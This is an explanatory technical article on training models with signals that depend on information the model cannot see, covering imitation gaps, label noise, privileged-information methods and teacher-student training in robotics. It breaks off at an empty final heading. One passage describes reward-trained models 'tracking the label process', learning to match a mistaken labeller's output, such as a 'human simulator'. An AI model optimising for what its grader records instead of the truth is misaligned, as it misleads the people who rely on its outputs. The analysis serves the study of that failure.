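# Training signals that depend on information the trained model cannot see

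## What a model learns from a signal it cannot fully explain

Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to examples instead of having someone write out the rules. The program, called a model, takes an input and produces an output. A training procedure uses a signal, such as a correct label, a record of what an expert did, or a score, to adjust the model's internal numbers so that later outputs match the signal better or score higher. The signal can depend on information the model did not receive. For example, a simulator can grade a robot on obstacles outside its camera's view, and a training procedure can use an answer key to score a language model that has only the question.

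Hidden information is anything the training signal depends on that is absent from the trained model's input. For example, suppose a patient's symptoms leave a 70% chance of a bacterial infection and a 30% chance of a viral one. Antibiotics are the right treatment only if the infection is bacterial. The right treatment scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. A laboratory test can identify the infection, but ordering it subtracts 0.1 from the score. The doctor whose records serve as training data always sees the test result before she meets the patient, so she treats everyone correctly and never orders the test. The model sees only the symptoms, so the test result is hidden information.

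Researchers call hidden information privileged when it is available in training but missing in use. *PriPG-RL* (2026), a paper on training an agent with the help of a better-informed planner, defines privileged information as task-relevant information beyond the learner's observation, from which one could compute that observation. The planner therefore has everything the learner has, and more. Likewise, in the formal model in *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), the state of the world generates the privileged information, which in turn generates the observation. The doctor, who has both the symptoms and the result, fits these definitions. Hidden information is a wider term, because a label can also depend on things nobody wrote down, such as how tired the labeller was.

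Some hidden information is recoverable, meaning that the model can infer it or find it out. The test result is recoverable if the model may order the test, and the answer to a sum is recoverable if the model can do the calculation. Information can also become recoverable over time. For example, a patient's failure to improve after a week is evidence that was not available at the first consultation. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) considers tasks where the learner's history of actions and observations eventually identifies the hidden fact, and where early mistakes can be repaired. In these tasks, learners trained on the situations that their own actions produce can match the expert's average performance in the long run, while learners trained only on recordings of the expert struggle.

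### Copying the doctor

Imitation learning trains one policy, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. (A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses actions or words from what it has observed.) The simplest version, behaviour cloning, takes recorded pairs of situation and action and raises the probability that the student gives to the recorded action. Write $x$ for what the student sees, $h$ for the hidden information and $a$ for the action. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best possible student copies the teacher's average behaviour over the hidden variable:

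$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid x, h)$$

The proof uses the usual training penalty, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's action. The student must give the same probabilities to all patients with the same symptoms, so the average penalty within that group depends only on those probabilities and on how often the teacher took each action. By Gibbs' inequality, it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's frequencies. In the example, the average penalty for prescribing antibiotics with probability $p$ is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.76 at $p = 0.9$. The theorem assumes that the student can represent any policy that depends only on $x$, and that training reaches the minimum.

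So the clone prescribes antibiotics 70% of the time, regardless of whether the infection is bacterial. It is right when the infection is bacterial and it prescribes them (0.7 × 0.7) or when the infection is viral and it does not (0.3 × 0.3), for a total of 0.58. Giving antibiotics to everybody would score 0.70. For a general probability $p$ above one half, the clone falls short of the best guess by $(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is largest at $p = 0.75$, where it equals 0.125. A clone that always takes its likelier action gets back to 0.70, but no such adjustment will make it order the test, because the records contain no test orders to copy. Weihs and colleagues call the discrepancy between teacher and student the imitation gap, and they measured its effects in simulated navigation.

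That missing behaviour can matter far more than the bad guesses. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closely related to the doctor's case. One of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening at the doors carries a penalty of 1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows the right door and never listens, so a student that imitates the expert opens a door at random. Ignoring the discount for delay, the student averages −45, while an agent that listens first gets 9.

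Cloning can also make the model's predictions wrong. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and which holds a frog, and always opens the prize box. A model trained on the expert's records, but not told which box holds the prize, picks one at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, because the opened box held the prize in every record. The true chance is one half. The model has treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, but only the expert's choice provides such evidence. A clone of the doctor that also filled in the diagnosis would make the same mistake. After each prescription, it would enter the matching infection with full confidence and be right 58% of the time. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence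 about their causes. Applying it requires knowing the causal structure, including the hidden variable.

### Predicting the infection, and earning the reward

Supervised prediction asks the model for an estimate of a label and penalises the distance between the two. Let $y$ be 1 for a bacterial infection and 0 for a viral one. With squared error, an output $q$ costs on average $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$. That is 0.30 for a confident $q = 1$ and 0.21 at the minimum, $q = 0.7$. In general the best output is the conditional mean, the average label among all cases with that input:

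$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x\,]$$

Here the hidden information does little harm. The model cannot identify the infection, but 0.7 is the right probability given the symptoms, and a model that outputs such numbers is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. (Squared error is one of the proper scoring rules, penalties that are lowest in expectation for the true probability.) The hidden information does more harm when the label is a quantity to act on. Christopher Bishop's 1994 technical report *Mixture Density Networks* points out that networks trained on squared error approximate the average of the targets, and that the average of several correct answers may not be correct. If the doctor gives 500 milligrams for a bacterial infection and nothing for a viral one, the model learns to recommend 350 milligrams, which the doctor would not give to any patient.

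Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good behaviour. The model tries actions, receives a number for each result, and training makes the better-paid actions more likely. Hidden information can go into calculating the reward $r$, but the policy still has to choose on the basis of $x$, so the best it can do is

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[\,r(a, x, h) \mid x\,]$$

Prescribing antibiotics to everyone earns an average reward of 0.70 and withholding them earns 0.30, so the trained model always prescribes. If it can order the test, at a penalty of 0.1, then testing first and treating accordingly earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. This plan is best as long as the penalty is below 0.30, the chance that the best guess is wrong. However, the model must try the plan often enough during training to learn how much reward it earns. That is a serious difficulty in longer tasks and a large part of the reason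 for using teachers.

### When the doctor makes mistakes

The three formulas contain the teacher's action, the label and the reward, not the truth. All of these come from a label-generating process, meaning the person, program or procedure that produces labels or rewards, with its errors and habits. Suppose the doctor distrusts positive results in patients with a runny nose because she thinks they have colds, and withholds antibiotics from 60% of those whose infection is bacterial. She still treats viral cases correctly. Consider a group of patients with runny noses whose symptoms, as before, leave a 70% chance of a bacterial infection.

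Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the formula for labels whose error rate varies with the input. If $\eta(x)$ is the true probability of a bacterial infection, $\rho_1(x)$ the chance that the record is wrong when the infection is bacterial and $\rho_0(x)$ the chance that it is wrong when the infection is viral, then the records show a bacterial infection with probability

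$$\bar\eta(x) = (1-\rho_1(x))\,\eta(x) + \rho_0(x)\,(1-\eta(x))$$

For these patients, that is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The table compares what each method learns from the two sets of records. The methods use the doctor's prescription as the action to copy, as the label, or as the standard for the reward. The values count the patients who actually get the right treatment, with a deduction for any test.

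| Training method | Learned from the faultless doctor | True value | Learned from the mistaken doctor | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | antibiotics 70% of the time | 0.58 | antibiotics 28% of the time | 0.41 |
| Squared error | outputs 0.70 | a number, no treatment | outputs 0.28 | a number, no treatment |
| Reward, no test available | always antibiotics | 0.70 | never antibiotics | 0.30 |
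| Reward, test available | test, then treat accordingly | 0.90 | never antibiotics, no test | 0.30 |

Reward training does worst here for the same reason that it did best before: it makes the model always choose the action with the higher reward. The model that withholds antibiotics scores 0.72 by the training reward. This is an example of tracking the label process, which means learning to predict what the label-generating process will output where that differs from the truth or the intended task. In the extreme form, called a human simulator, a model answers every question as a human judge would. The outcome depends on how often the doctor is wrong. If she had overruled 40% of the positive results, the reward-trained model with access to the test would have matched her records best by testing and treating accordingly, at 0.62 against 0.58, and its patients would have had the full 0.90.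 A reward based on whether patients recovered would have avoided the effect of her habit altogether.

Label errors can also be fairly harmless. Menon and colleagues prove that the best yes-or-no decision stays the same if the label is equally likely to flip in either direction and flips less than half the time for every input. With a 20% chance of a flip, the learned probability drops from 70% to 62%, which is still above 50%. But the probability is now wrong, so a clinic that gave antibiotics only above 65% would wrongly withhold them.

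More records of the same kind do not help, because a recorded rate of 28% could come from a careful doctor whose patients seldom have bacterial infections or from a mistaken one whose patients mostly do. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a general limit. When errors depend on both the input and the true label, the worst-case error of any learning method has a floor proportional to the average rate of wrong labels, however large the sample. Getting below that floor requires some correctly labelled examples or strong assumptions about the data.

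In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from survey research to split labelling errors into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator and circumstances such as fatigue. They found evidence of all three, and of a further component they call relational alignment, in a dataset where several people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. A model that sees only the item can learn the errors that depend on the item, but it averages over annotators and their circumstances unless something in the input reveals who did the labelling.

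This is a natural concern in medicine. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that mismeasured health data can make algorithms reproduce and even magnify existing errors. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe an algorithm meant to automate a radiologist. It predicts the diagnoses she makes in the moment, but its builders hope for the judgments she would make after careful thought.

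### Which side knows more, and where the information enters

Either the source of a training signal or the model can have information the other lacks. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a human demonstrator often has richer senses than a robot, but the robot may record some things faster and more precisely than any human. When the source has less information than the model, the model typically learns wasteful behavior. If the doctor worked from symptoms and ordered the test for everyone, a clone that received the test result along with the symptoms would order the test again and lose 0.1 for information it already had. When the source has more information, the model can learn to guess with an expert's confidence. The rest of the discussion covers this second case.

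Its extra knowledge can enter training at four places.

- The target copied. In self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that was given extra text. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studies the case where the copy has the solution to a problem and the student has only the problem.
- The critic, a network used only in training that estimates how much reward will follow, so that the policy can be adjusted. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the reference answer to the critic, while the policy gets just the prompt and the text it has written so far.
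- The reward. In the setup of *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a program compares the model's output with a reference solution and returns a score.
- The truth label. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical training marks it true and one without marks it false, and neither one's schooling appears in the sentence that the model will see.

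## Classifiers trained with extra facts about each example or its annotator

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example biopsy images into cancerous and harmless. The people who assemble its training data often have more than an image and a label, such as the pathologist's written report, a record of what happened to the patient afterwards, or a note of who labelled the image and how long it took. The finished classifier will have only the image. Since 2006, researchers have been trying to use such facts in training without letting the final decision depend on them.

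Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of the support vector machine, originally called this learning using hidden information. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, renamed it learning using privileged information, the name still in use. Gavrilov's slides on that paper, *SVM+* (2012), list its test cases. One was placing proteins in a hierarchy from their amino-acid sequences, with their three-dimensional structures as the extra facts. Another was telling fives from eights in 10-by-10-pixel images. Here the extra facts came from an independent expert, who wrote a poetic description of each training digit. The researchers turned the descriptions into 21 scores for qualities such as aggressiveness and stability.

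### Using the extra facts to find the hard examples

A support vector machine looks for a flat boundary between two classes. Write $z_i$ for the features of example $i$ and $y_i$ for its label, which is +1 or −1. The machine chooses weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$y_i\,(w\cdot z_i+b)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i$$

The slack $\xi_i$ is zero for an example clearly on the correct side of the boundary and above 1 for an example on the wrong side. Training keeps both the weights and the total slack small.

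Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, restate the theory behind the method. If some boundary separates the training data perfectly, there are no slacks to estimate, and the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Otherwise the excess error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. At the fast rate, 320 examples give about the same bound as 100,000 at the slow one. They guess that the rate is slower because the machine has to estimate a slack for every example as well as the weights, and so always has more unknowns than data.

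A teacher who knew the slacks of the best possible boundary could simply hand them over. Vapnik and Vashist proved that learning would then proceed at the fast rate. Real teachers do not know the slacks, but they can supply extra facts $x^*_i$ from which to estimate them. Their method, SVM+, replaces the separate slacks with a single correcting function of those facts, $\xi_i = w^*\cdot z^*_i+b^*$, where $z^*_i$ is a vector of features computed from $x^*_i$. It fits the boundary and the correcting function together by minimising

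$$\tfrac12\left(\|w\|^2+\gamma\|w^*\|^2\right)+C\sum_i\left(w^*\cdot z^*_i+b^*\right)$$

subject to the constraint above and to the slacks not being negative. The constants $\gamma$ and $C$ set the balance between the terms. If a pathologist describes a piece of tissue as ambiguous, the correcting function can allow it a large slack, and the boundary does not have to bend to fit it. After training, the correcting function has no further use. The classifier decides by the sign of $w\cdot z+b$, which depends on the image alone.

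However, the fast rate is not guaranteed. Vapnik and Izmailov's bound on the error has two parts. The first is how often the correcting function permits a mistake, and the second shrinks as $(h+h^*)/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $h$ and $h^*$ measure how flexible the boundary and the correcting function are. In standard situations the first part approaches its best value only as $\sqrt{h^*/n}$, so learning the correcting function becomes the slow step. The fast rate requires extra facts that account for the difficult examples by a rule that is itself quick to learn. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that a really intelligent teacher can choose such facts. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions on the extra facts under which a related method learns much faster. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) still says that the $1/n$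 rate holds under certain conditions.

At most, the method helps the classifier reach the best image-only rule sooner.

### Copying a better-informed teacher's probabilities

In distillation, one network learns to match the probabilities that another network outputs. David Lopez-Paz, Léon Bottou, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik, in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2016), treated this and Vapnik's idea as two cases of one method, generalized distillation. First they train a teacher to predict the labels from the extra facts. Next they divide the teacher's raw scores by a temperature $T$ and turn them into probabilities $s_i$, called soft labels. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities closer together. Finally they train a student $f$, which sees only the ordinary input, to minimise

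$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than from the labels. Self-distillation of language models uses the same approach.

A soft label can show that an example is borderline, which a plain yes or no cannot. The patients from before, whose symptoms leave a 70% chance of a bacterial infection, illustrate how much this helps. Suppose a nurse's note, available only in training, splits them into two equal groups with chances of 90% and 50%. A teacher that reads the notes gives soft labels of 0.9 and 0.5. These average 0.7, so the student is still trained toward the same number, but the soft labels vary much less around it than ones and zeros do (a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.21).

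In this simplest case, the note doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, because the teacher has to learn the 0.9 and the 0.5 from the same patients. When the student averages the teacher's two estimates over those patients, it gets exactly the overall frequency that it could have counted from the plain labels. For the note to help, the teacher needs something more to learn from, such as similarities between patients with different symptoms, or additional patients who have notes but no confirmed diagnosis. A note that revealed the infection outright would be no better for the same patients, because at a temperature of 1 the soft labels would repeat the plain labels.

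### Blaming the annotator for the errors

The extra facts can also describe how an example was labelled rather than the example itself. In *Transfer and Marginalize*, Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) imagine a lazy annotator who labels images at random. A large network trained without annotator identities will memorise the random labels, which worsens the features it extracts from the images. If the network also receives the annotator's identity, it can learn that this person's labels are unrelated to the image.

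TRAM uses one network with two output heads. A shared part turns the image into features. The first head receives these features together with the facts about the annotator, and the second head receives the features alone. Both heads learn to predict the recorded label, but only the first head's errors adjust the shared part. After training, only the second head is needed, so the classifier takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

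Write $a$ for the facts about the annotator. The second head approximates the average prediction over all the annotators who might have labelled the image:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x)\,da$$

Computing this integral directly would require modelling which annotators see which images and running the network many times per image. Training the second head on the labels avoids both, because its expected penalty is lowest when it outputs this average.

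It is also what an ordinary network would learn from unlimited data, which limits what TRAM can do about bad labels. Suppose half the records of patients with runny noses come from the faultless doctor and half from the one who distrusts positive tests. The first head can learn that the faultless doctor diagnoses a bacterial infection in 70% of these patients and the distrustful one in 28%. The second head still learns the average, 49%, because nothing in the training data shows which doctor is right. TRAM can protect the features from haphazard errors, but it does not by itself stop a classifier from learning to predict the recorded labels instead of the truth.

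Collier and colleagues tested it on three datasets. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, labelled by crowd workers. It also records each worker's identity, reaction time and experience. In the sample of labels they used, 79.4% were correct. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they replaced the human annotators with 16 trained models, plus a simulated annotator that labelled about 10% of the images at random. The extra facts were which model supplied the label and the probability it gave that label. In Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, the extra facts are about the comment rather than the annotator, with 24 attributes recording which identities it mentions, such as female or Christian. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

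| Training method | CIFAR-10H | Relabelled ImageNet | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra facts | 67.0 | 71.7 | 97.8 |
| Average facts filled in at test time | 70.1 | 65.1 | 98.2 |
| Averaging over many sampled facts | 70.3 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| TRAM | 70.1 | 72.5 | 98.2 |
| Distillation without extra facts | 70.1 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| Generalized distillation | 70.2 | 72.7 | 97.8 |
| TRAM combined with distillation | 71.8 | 73.8 | 98.2 |

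TRAM beat ordinary training on all three datasets, by up to 3.1 points. On CIFAR-10H, its confidence in a label rose steadily with the reliability of the annotator who gave it, although none of the features recorded reliability. The ordinary network was overconfident in labels from unreliable annotators. But distillation from a teacher that had no extra facts (fifth row of the table) did as well as TRAM on both image datasets, and giving that teacher the extra facts added a tenth of a point.

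### Shortcuts that protect and shortcuts that starve

Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, kept the methods fixed and changed the facts. Besides the real annotator facts, they tried three artificial kinds: an indicator of whether the label was wrong, the recorded label itself, and a combination that showed the indicator always but the recorded label only when it was wrong. They used the noisiest versions of their datasets. In the version of CIFAR-10H, for example, they picked a wrong label wherever any annotator had given one, which left 35.4% correct. These are TRAM's accuracies on correct labels, in per cent:

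| Dataset | No extra facts | Real annotator facts | Wrong-label indicator | Recorded label | Recorded label only if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 55.0 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 48.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 34.9 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-PI | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 56.5 |

The collapse in the fifth column happens because the first head can predict the label from the extra facts alone, so it reaches perfect training accuracy without using the image. With no errors left to learn from, it stops improving the shared features. The second head then has nearly useless features to work with, so more informative facts can produce a worse classifier.

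In the last column, the model can use the same shortcut only for the wrong labels. The first head memorises those labels from the extra facts without changing the shared features, which develop from the correctly labelled images. Real annotator facts worked similarly on CIFAR-10H, where they worked better than even a perfect indicator of which labels were wrong. A two-valued indicator marks the wrong labels but does not help the head memorise them. In CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the annotator facts were averages over batches of images, too coarse to identify individual mistakes, and they brought no gain.

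The balance also depends on the size of each part of the network. With a larger head for the annotator facts, the network used the shortcut more and the results improved. Enlarging the shared part beyond a certain point reduced use of the shortcut and worsened the results, because the network could then memorise the wrong labels from the images.

If memorising is what matters, the extra facts need not mean anything. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave each training example its own vector of random numbers as well as the annotator facts. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N, where the annotator facts alone had not improved it.

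### Does any knowledge transfer?

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues (2025) doubt that these methods transfer any knowledge from the extra facts, and find little theoretical justification for expecting them to. They argue that the gains reported for generalized distillation and for the family of methods that includes TRAM often come from anomalies in the datasets or changes in the model's design. In their own experiments, across a wide variety of applications, the leading methods failed to transfer this knowledge effectively.

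Much of the earlier evidence fits this. Distillation improved image classification equally with and without the extra facts, and random vectors can hardly contain information about photographs. But the content of the facts clearly matters too. The last four columns of the second table come from the same method, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10H ranges from 38.3% to 67.8% depending only on which facts it received. However, creating the most helpful artificial facts requires knowing which labels are wrong, and anyone who knew that could remove those labels from the training data. The best evidence for real facts comes from CIFAR-10H, which has detailed records of who gave each label. The design alone seems unlikely to explain the ten-point gain there, since the same design gained nothing with the coarse facts of CIFAR-10N.

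Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) agree in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* that the existing theoretical guarantees are tied to particular algorithms. They distinguish the potential of extra facts, meaning how much better a predictor could do if it still had them at test time, from the part of that improvement that a predictor without them can achieve. To estimate the potential, they fix a distribution over predictors before training and average $e^{-\beta r}$ over it, where $r$ is a predictor's error on the training data and $\beta$ is a chosen constant. They compute this average for predictors with the extra facts and for predictors without them, then subtract the logarithm of the second average from that of the first. A positive difference means that the predictor with the facts has the tighter guarantee on its error. In their two sets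 of experiments, on simple statistical models, the difference tracked the actual gain at test time.

A large potential does not guarantee a gain. A model that still had the laboratory test result when making predictions would never be wrong about the infection, but with enough training data, using the result in training does not improve a model that sees only symptoms.

### Training teacher and student together

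Extra facts are more clearly useful when few examples have labels but many have the extra facts. Suppose that many more patients have a nurse's note than a confirmed diagnosis. A teacher can learn from the diagnosed patients what the notes imply, then give the student estimated labels for the rest. With $n$ diagnosed patients and a very large number of others, the expected squared error of the student's estimate of the 70% falls from $0.21/n$ to about $0.17/n$. If the notes identified the infection perfectly, each undiagnosed patient would improve the estimate as much as a diagnosed one.

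If the notes are weak or noisy, the same procedure can produce a student that performs worse than a model trained on the labelled examples alone, an outcome known as negative transfer. *Coupled Training with Privileged Information and Unlabeled Data* (Shi, Hagrass and Klusowski, 2026) explains that the teacher fits accidental patterns in the extra facts of its few labelled examples, and the student is then trained on the teacher's mistakes as if they were true labels for thousands of others. The risk is greatest when the extra facts barely improve on the ordinary input, or when they consist of many irrelevant measurements.

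Their remedy is to fit the teacher $g$ and the student $f$ with one objective. With $n$ labelled examples, $m$ unlabelled ones and $w$ for the extra facts, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(y-f(x)\big)^2+\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\big(g(x,w)-f(x)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(y-g(x,w)\big)^2$$

The middle term moves the student towards the teacher and the teacher towards what the student can predict. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the labels constrain the teacher. When it is close to zero, the teacher can match the student's predictions everywhere, and the result is ordinary training on the labelled examples. When it is very large, the method becomes the two-stage procedure. Shi and colleagues choose $\lambda$, and therefore how much the extra facts count, by testing on labelled examples held out from training.

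If the two model classes contain the right functions, the best student given unlimited data is provably the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The extra facts can therefore reduce only the error that comes from having limited data. The size of this reduction depends on the correlation between the teacher's errors and the student's. When the correlation is low, the main term in the error bound shrinks with the total number of examples, $n+m$, almost as if all had labels. When the correlation is high and $\lambda$ is small, it shrinks only with the number of labeled examples, $n$. Nobody can observe this correlation in practice, and the proof covers only squared error.

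In one experiment, models predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, with the more complex acoustic measurements available only in training. The mean squared error was 77.3 without the extra measurements, 83.3 with the two-stage procedure and 72.6 with joint training. These figures come from a single split of the patients, but joint training beat both alternatives in six of the eight splits tested.

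A second experiment used 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples to predict whether a bank's customers would take out a deposit. The extra facts included how long the sales call lasted, and the researchers corrupted them to imitate poor records. They measured the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability, where lower is better. Averaged over 26 runs, it was 0.0893 without the extra facts, 0.0928 for the two-stage procedure, 0.0907 for generalized distillation and 0.0881 for joint training. Joint training beat the model without extra facts in 22 of the runs, though by little more than 1% on average. SVM+ scored 0.1470, worse than the 0.100 from predicting a probability of 11.3% for everybody, which is about the share of customers who took the deposit. This may be partly because support vector machines do not naturally output probabilities.

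## Robots and driving agents taught by a teacher that sees everything

Unlike a classifier's answers, a robot's actions affect the next input it receives, so the robot can collect evidence about hidden information as it goes if it has learned to. Researchers usually train such agents in simulators, which track the exact position of everything in the scene, so it is easy to give a teacher complete information.

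### A driving teacher with a map

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) taught an agent to drive from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A hand-programmed autopilot with access to the simulator's internal state supplied 100 drives, about four hours in all. Training had two stages.

1. The teacher, a neural network, received a map of the area ahead of the car, showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It learned by behaviour cloning to predict the next few points on the autopilot's path.
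2. The student received the picture from one forward-facing camera instead of the map, and learned to predict the same points as the teacher. It trained first on the recorded drives and then on situations it got into by driving itself, for which the teacher supplied the correct path. This way of collecting labels is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

Both networks also received the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". An ordinary controller turned the predicted points into steering, throttle and braking.

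In a town and weather that were new to it, the student completed every route in the original CARLA benchmark. The best earlier system had completed 90% of the routes on the hardest task, which included traffic. On NoCrash, a benchmark that counts collisions as failures, the student completed 85% of the routes in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the best earlier system.

This success depended on labels that recordings cannot supply, not on hidden information alone. On one of the benchmark's tasks, a student that copied the autopilot directly from images succeeded 20% of the time, and one that copied the map-reading teacher on the same recordings succeeded 16%. Success rose to 64% when the teacher also labelled the situations that the student drove into, and to 96% when the teacher instead gave a path for all four navigation commands at every moment, not just for the current one. With both,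 the success rate reached 100%.

Better labels only help if the student can infer from the image what the teacher got from the map. Here it mostly could, because the map covered the area in front of the car and a forward-facing camera shows most of what was on it, though not a pedestrian behind a parked van. Chen and colleagues' results in a later version of the simulator suggest that the remaining difficulty was learning to interpret images. In familiar weather, the student completed 100%, 94% and 51% of the NoCrash routes in empty, regular and dense traffic, about the same as its teacher's 100%, 95% and 46%. In new weather, the student completed 70%, 62% and 39%, while the teacher, whose map does not show the weather, completed 100%, 93% and 45%.

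### A walking robot that estimates what it cannot measure

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) showed in *RMA* that a robot can often use its own recent movements to infer facts that a single camera image does not reveal, such as how slippery the ground is. Their four-legged robot walks without a camera.

A policy first learned to walk in simulation by reinforcement learning, with access to 17 hidden quantities, including friction, load and the strength of each motor. An encoder network compressed these into eight numbers, $z$, and passed them to the policy. Reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the policy together, so $z$ came to represent whatever mattered for walking. A second network then learned to estimate $z$ from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions by minimising $\|\hat z - z\|^2$, where $\hat z$ is the estimate. On the real robot, $\hat z$ replaces $z$.

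The method works because the same command moves a leg differently on ice than on concrete. In simulated tests with changing conditions, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 76.2% when it was given the true $z$. A policy trained to cope with all the conditions without any information about them succeeded in 62.4%.

Estimating the 17 quantities directly gave only 56.5%. Different combinations of them can affect the legs in the same way, so the history doesn't always reveal which combination is present, but the policy doesn't require that information. In the driving experiments too, learning what the hidden information implied for the action worked better than reconstructing it. When Chen and colleagues trained one network to predict the map from the camera image and another to drive from the predicted map, success in the new town and weather was 62% at best. Images even slightly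 different from the training images produced wrong maps, which made the driving network fail, and more varied training data only partly fixed this.

The real robot, with plastic wrapped around its feet, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. In one recorded attempt, the estimates changed shortly after the robot began to slip. The method is limited because the robot learns about the ground only by stepping on it. Sudden large drops on the way down stairs sometimes made it fall.

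Researchers still train robot arms and humanoids with fully informed teachers. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes several such systems and their main difficulty, which is that situations that call for different actions can look the same to the student. A walking robot senses the ground as it moves, so copying its teacher's gait also gives it the information it needs. The difficulty is much greater when the information comes only from an action that the teacher has no reason to take.

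### Copying a teacher that never has to look

Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Poisoned Doors. It has $N \ge 3$ doors. The first has a combination lock, and opening it earns 1. The code never changes, so an agent can learn it. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random for each game, earns 2, and each of the rest loses 2. The teacher knows which door earns 2 and always opens it immediately.

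The student sees identical doors. The theorem from the first section says that it will learn the teacher's average behaviour, which is to open each unlocked door equally often. It then earns on average

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\cdot 2+\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot(-2)=-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}$$

With four doors this is −0.67, and with many doors it approaches −2. Without the hidden information, the best policy is to enter the code and earn 1. The teacher never opens the locked door, so its games contain no example of that policy.

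The theorem also covers tasks with many steps, as long as the description of each situation includes the full history. The student then learns the teacher's average behaviour at every step. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a line, with the goal at one end. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the student can see one step ahead. The teacher walks straight to the goal in 10 steps. The best uninformed policy is to walk towards one end and turn back if the goal is not there, which takes 19 steps on average. If training covers all positions and histories equally, the student instead goes left or right at random until it can see an end. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and 91 steps in total to reach the goal.

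A fully informed teacher gains nothing by looking for information, and the better it is at the task, the more reliably its demonstrations leave that behaviour out. Language models whose teachers have read the answer can fail in the same way. Weihs and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the agent had to cross a dark grid full of lava and could switch on the lights. The teacher took the shortest path whether the lights were on or off, and never switched them on. Students trained by imitation alone earned an average reward of 0 out of a possible 1.

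DAgger does not solve this problem. It labels the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, but the labels still depend on what only the teacher can see. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested both explanations of failure in a grid with obstacles. The teacher saw all the neighbouring cells, while the student saw only the three in front of it and had to turn to see others. The teacher always reached the goal, but a clone reached it in only 12% of trials and a student trained with DAgger in 15%. When the students had the same information as the teacher, in this task and three others, every imitation method matched or approached the teacher, so the methods themselves were evidently good enough.

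### A scheduler that knows who will call

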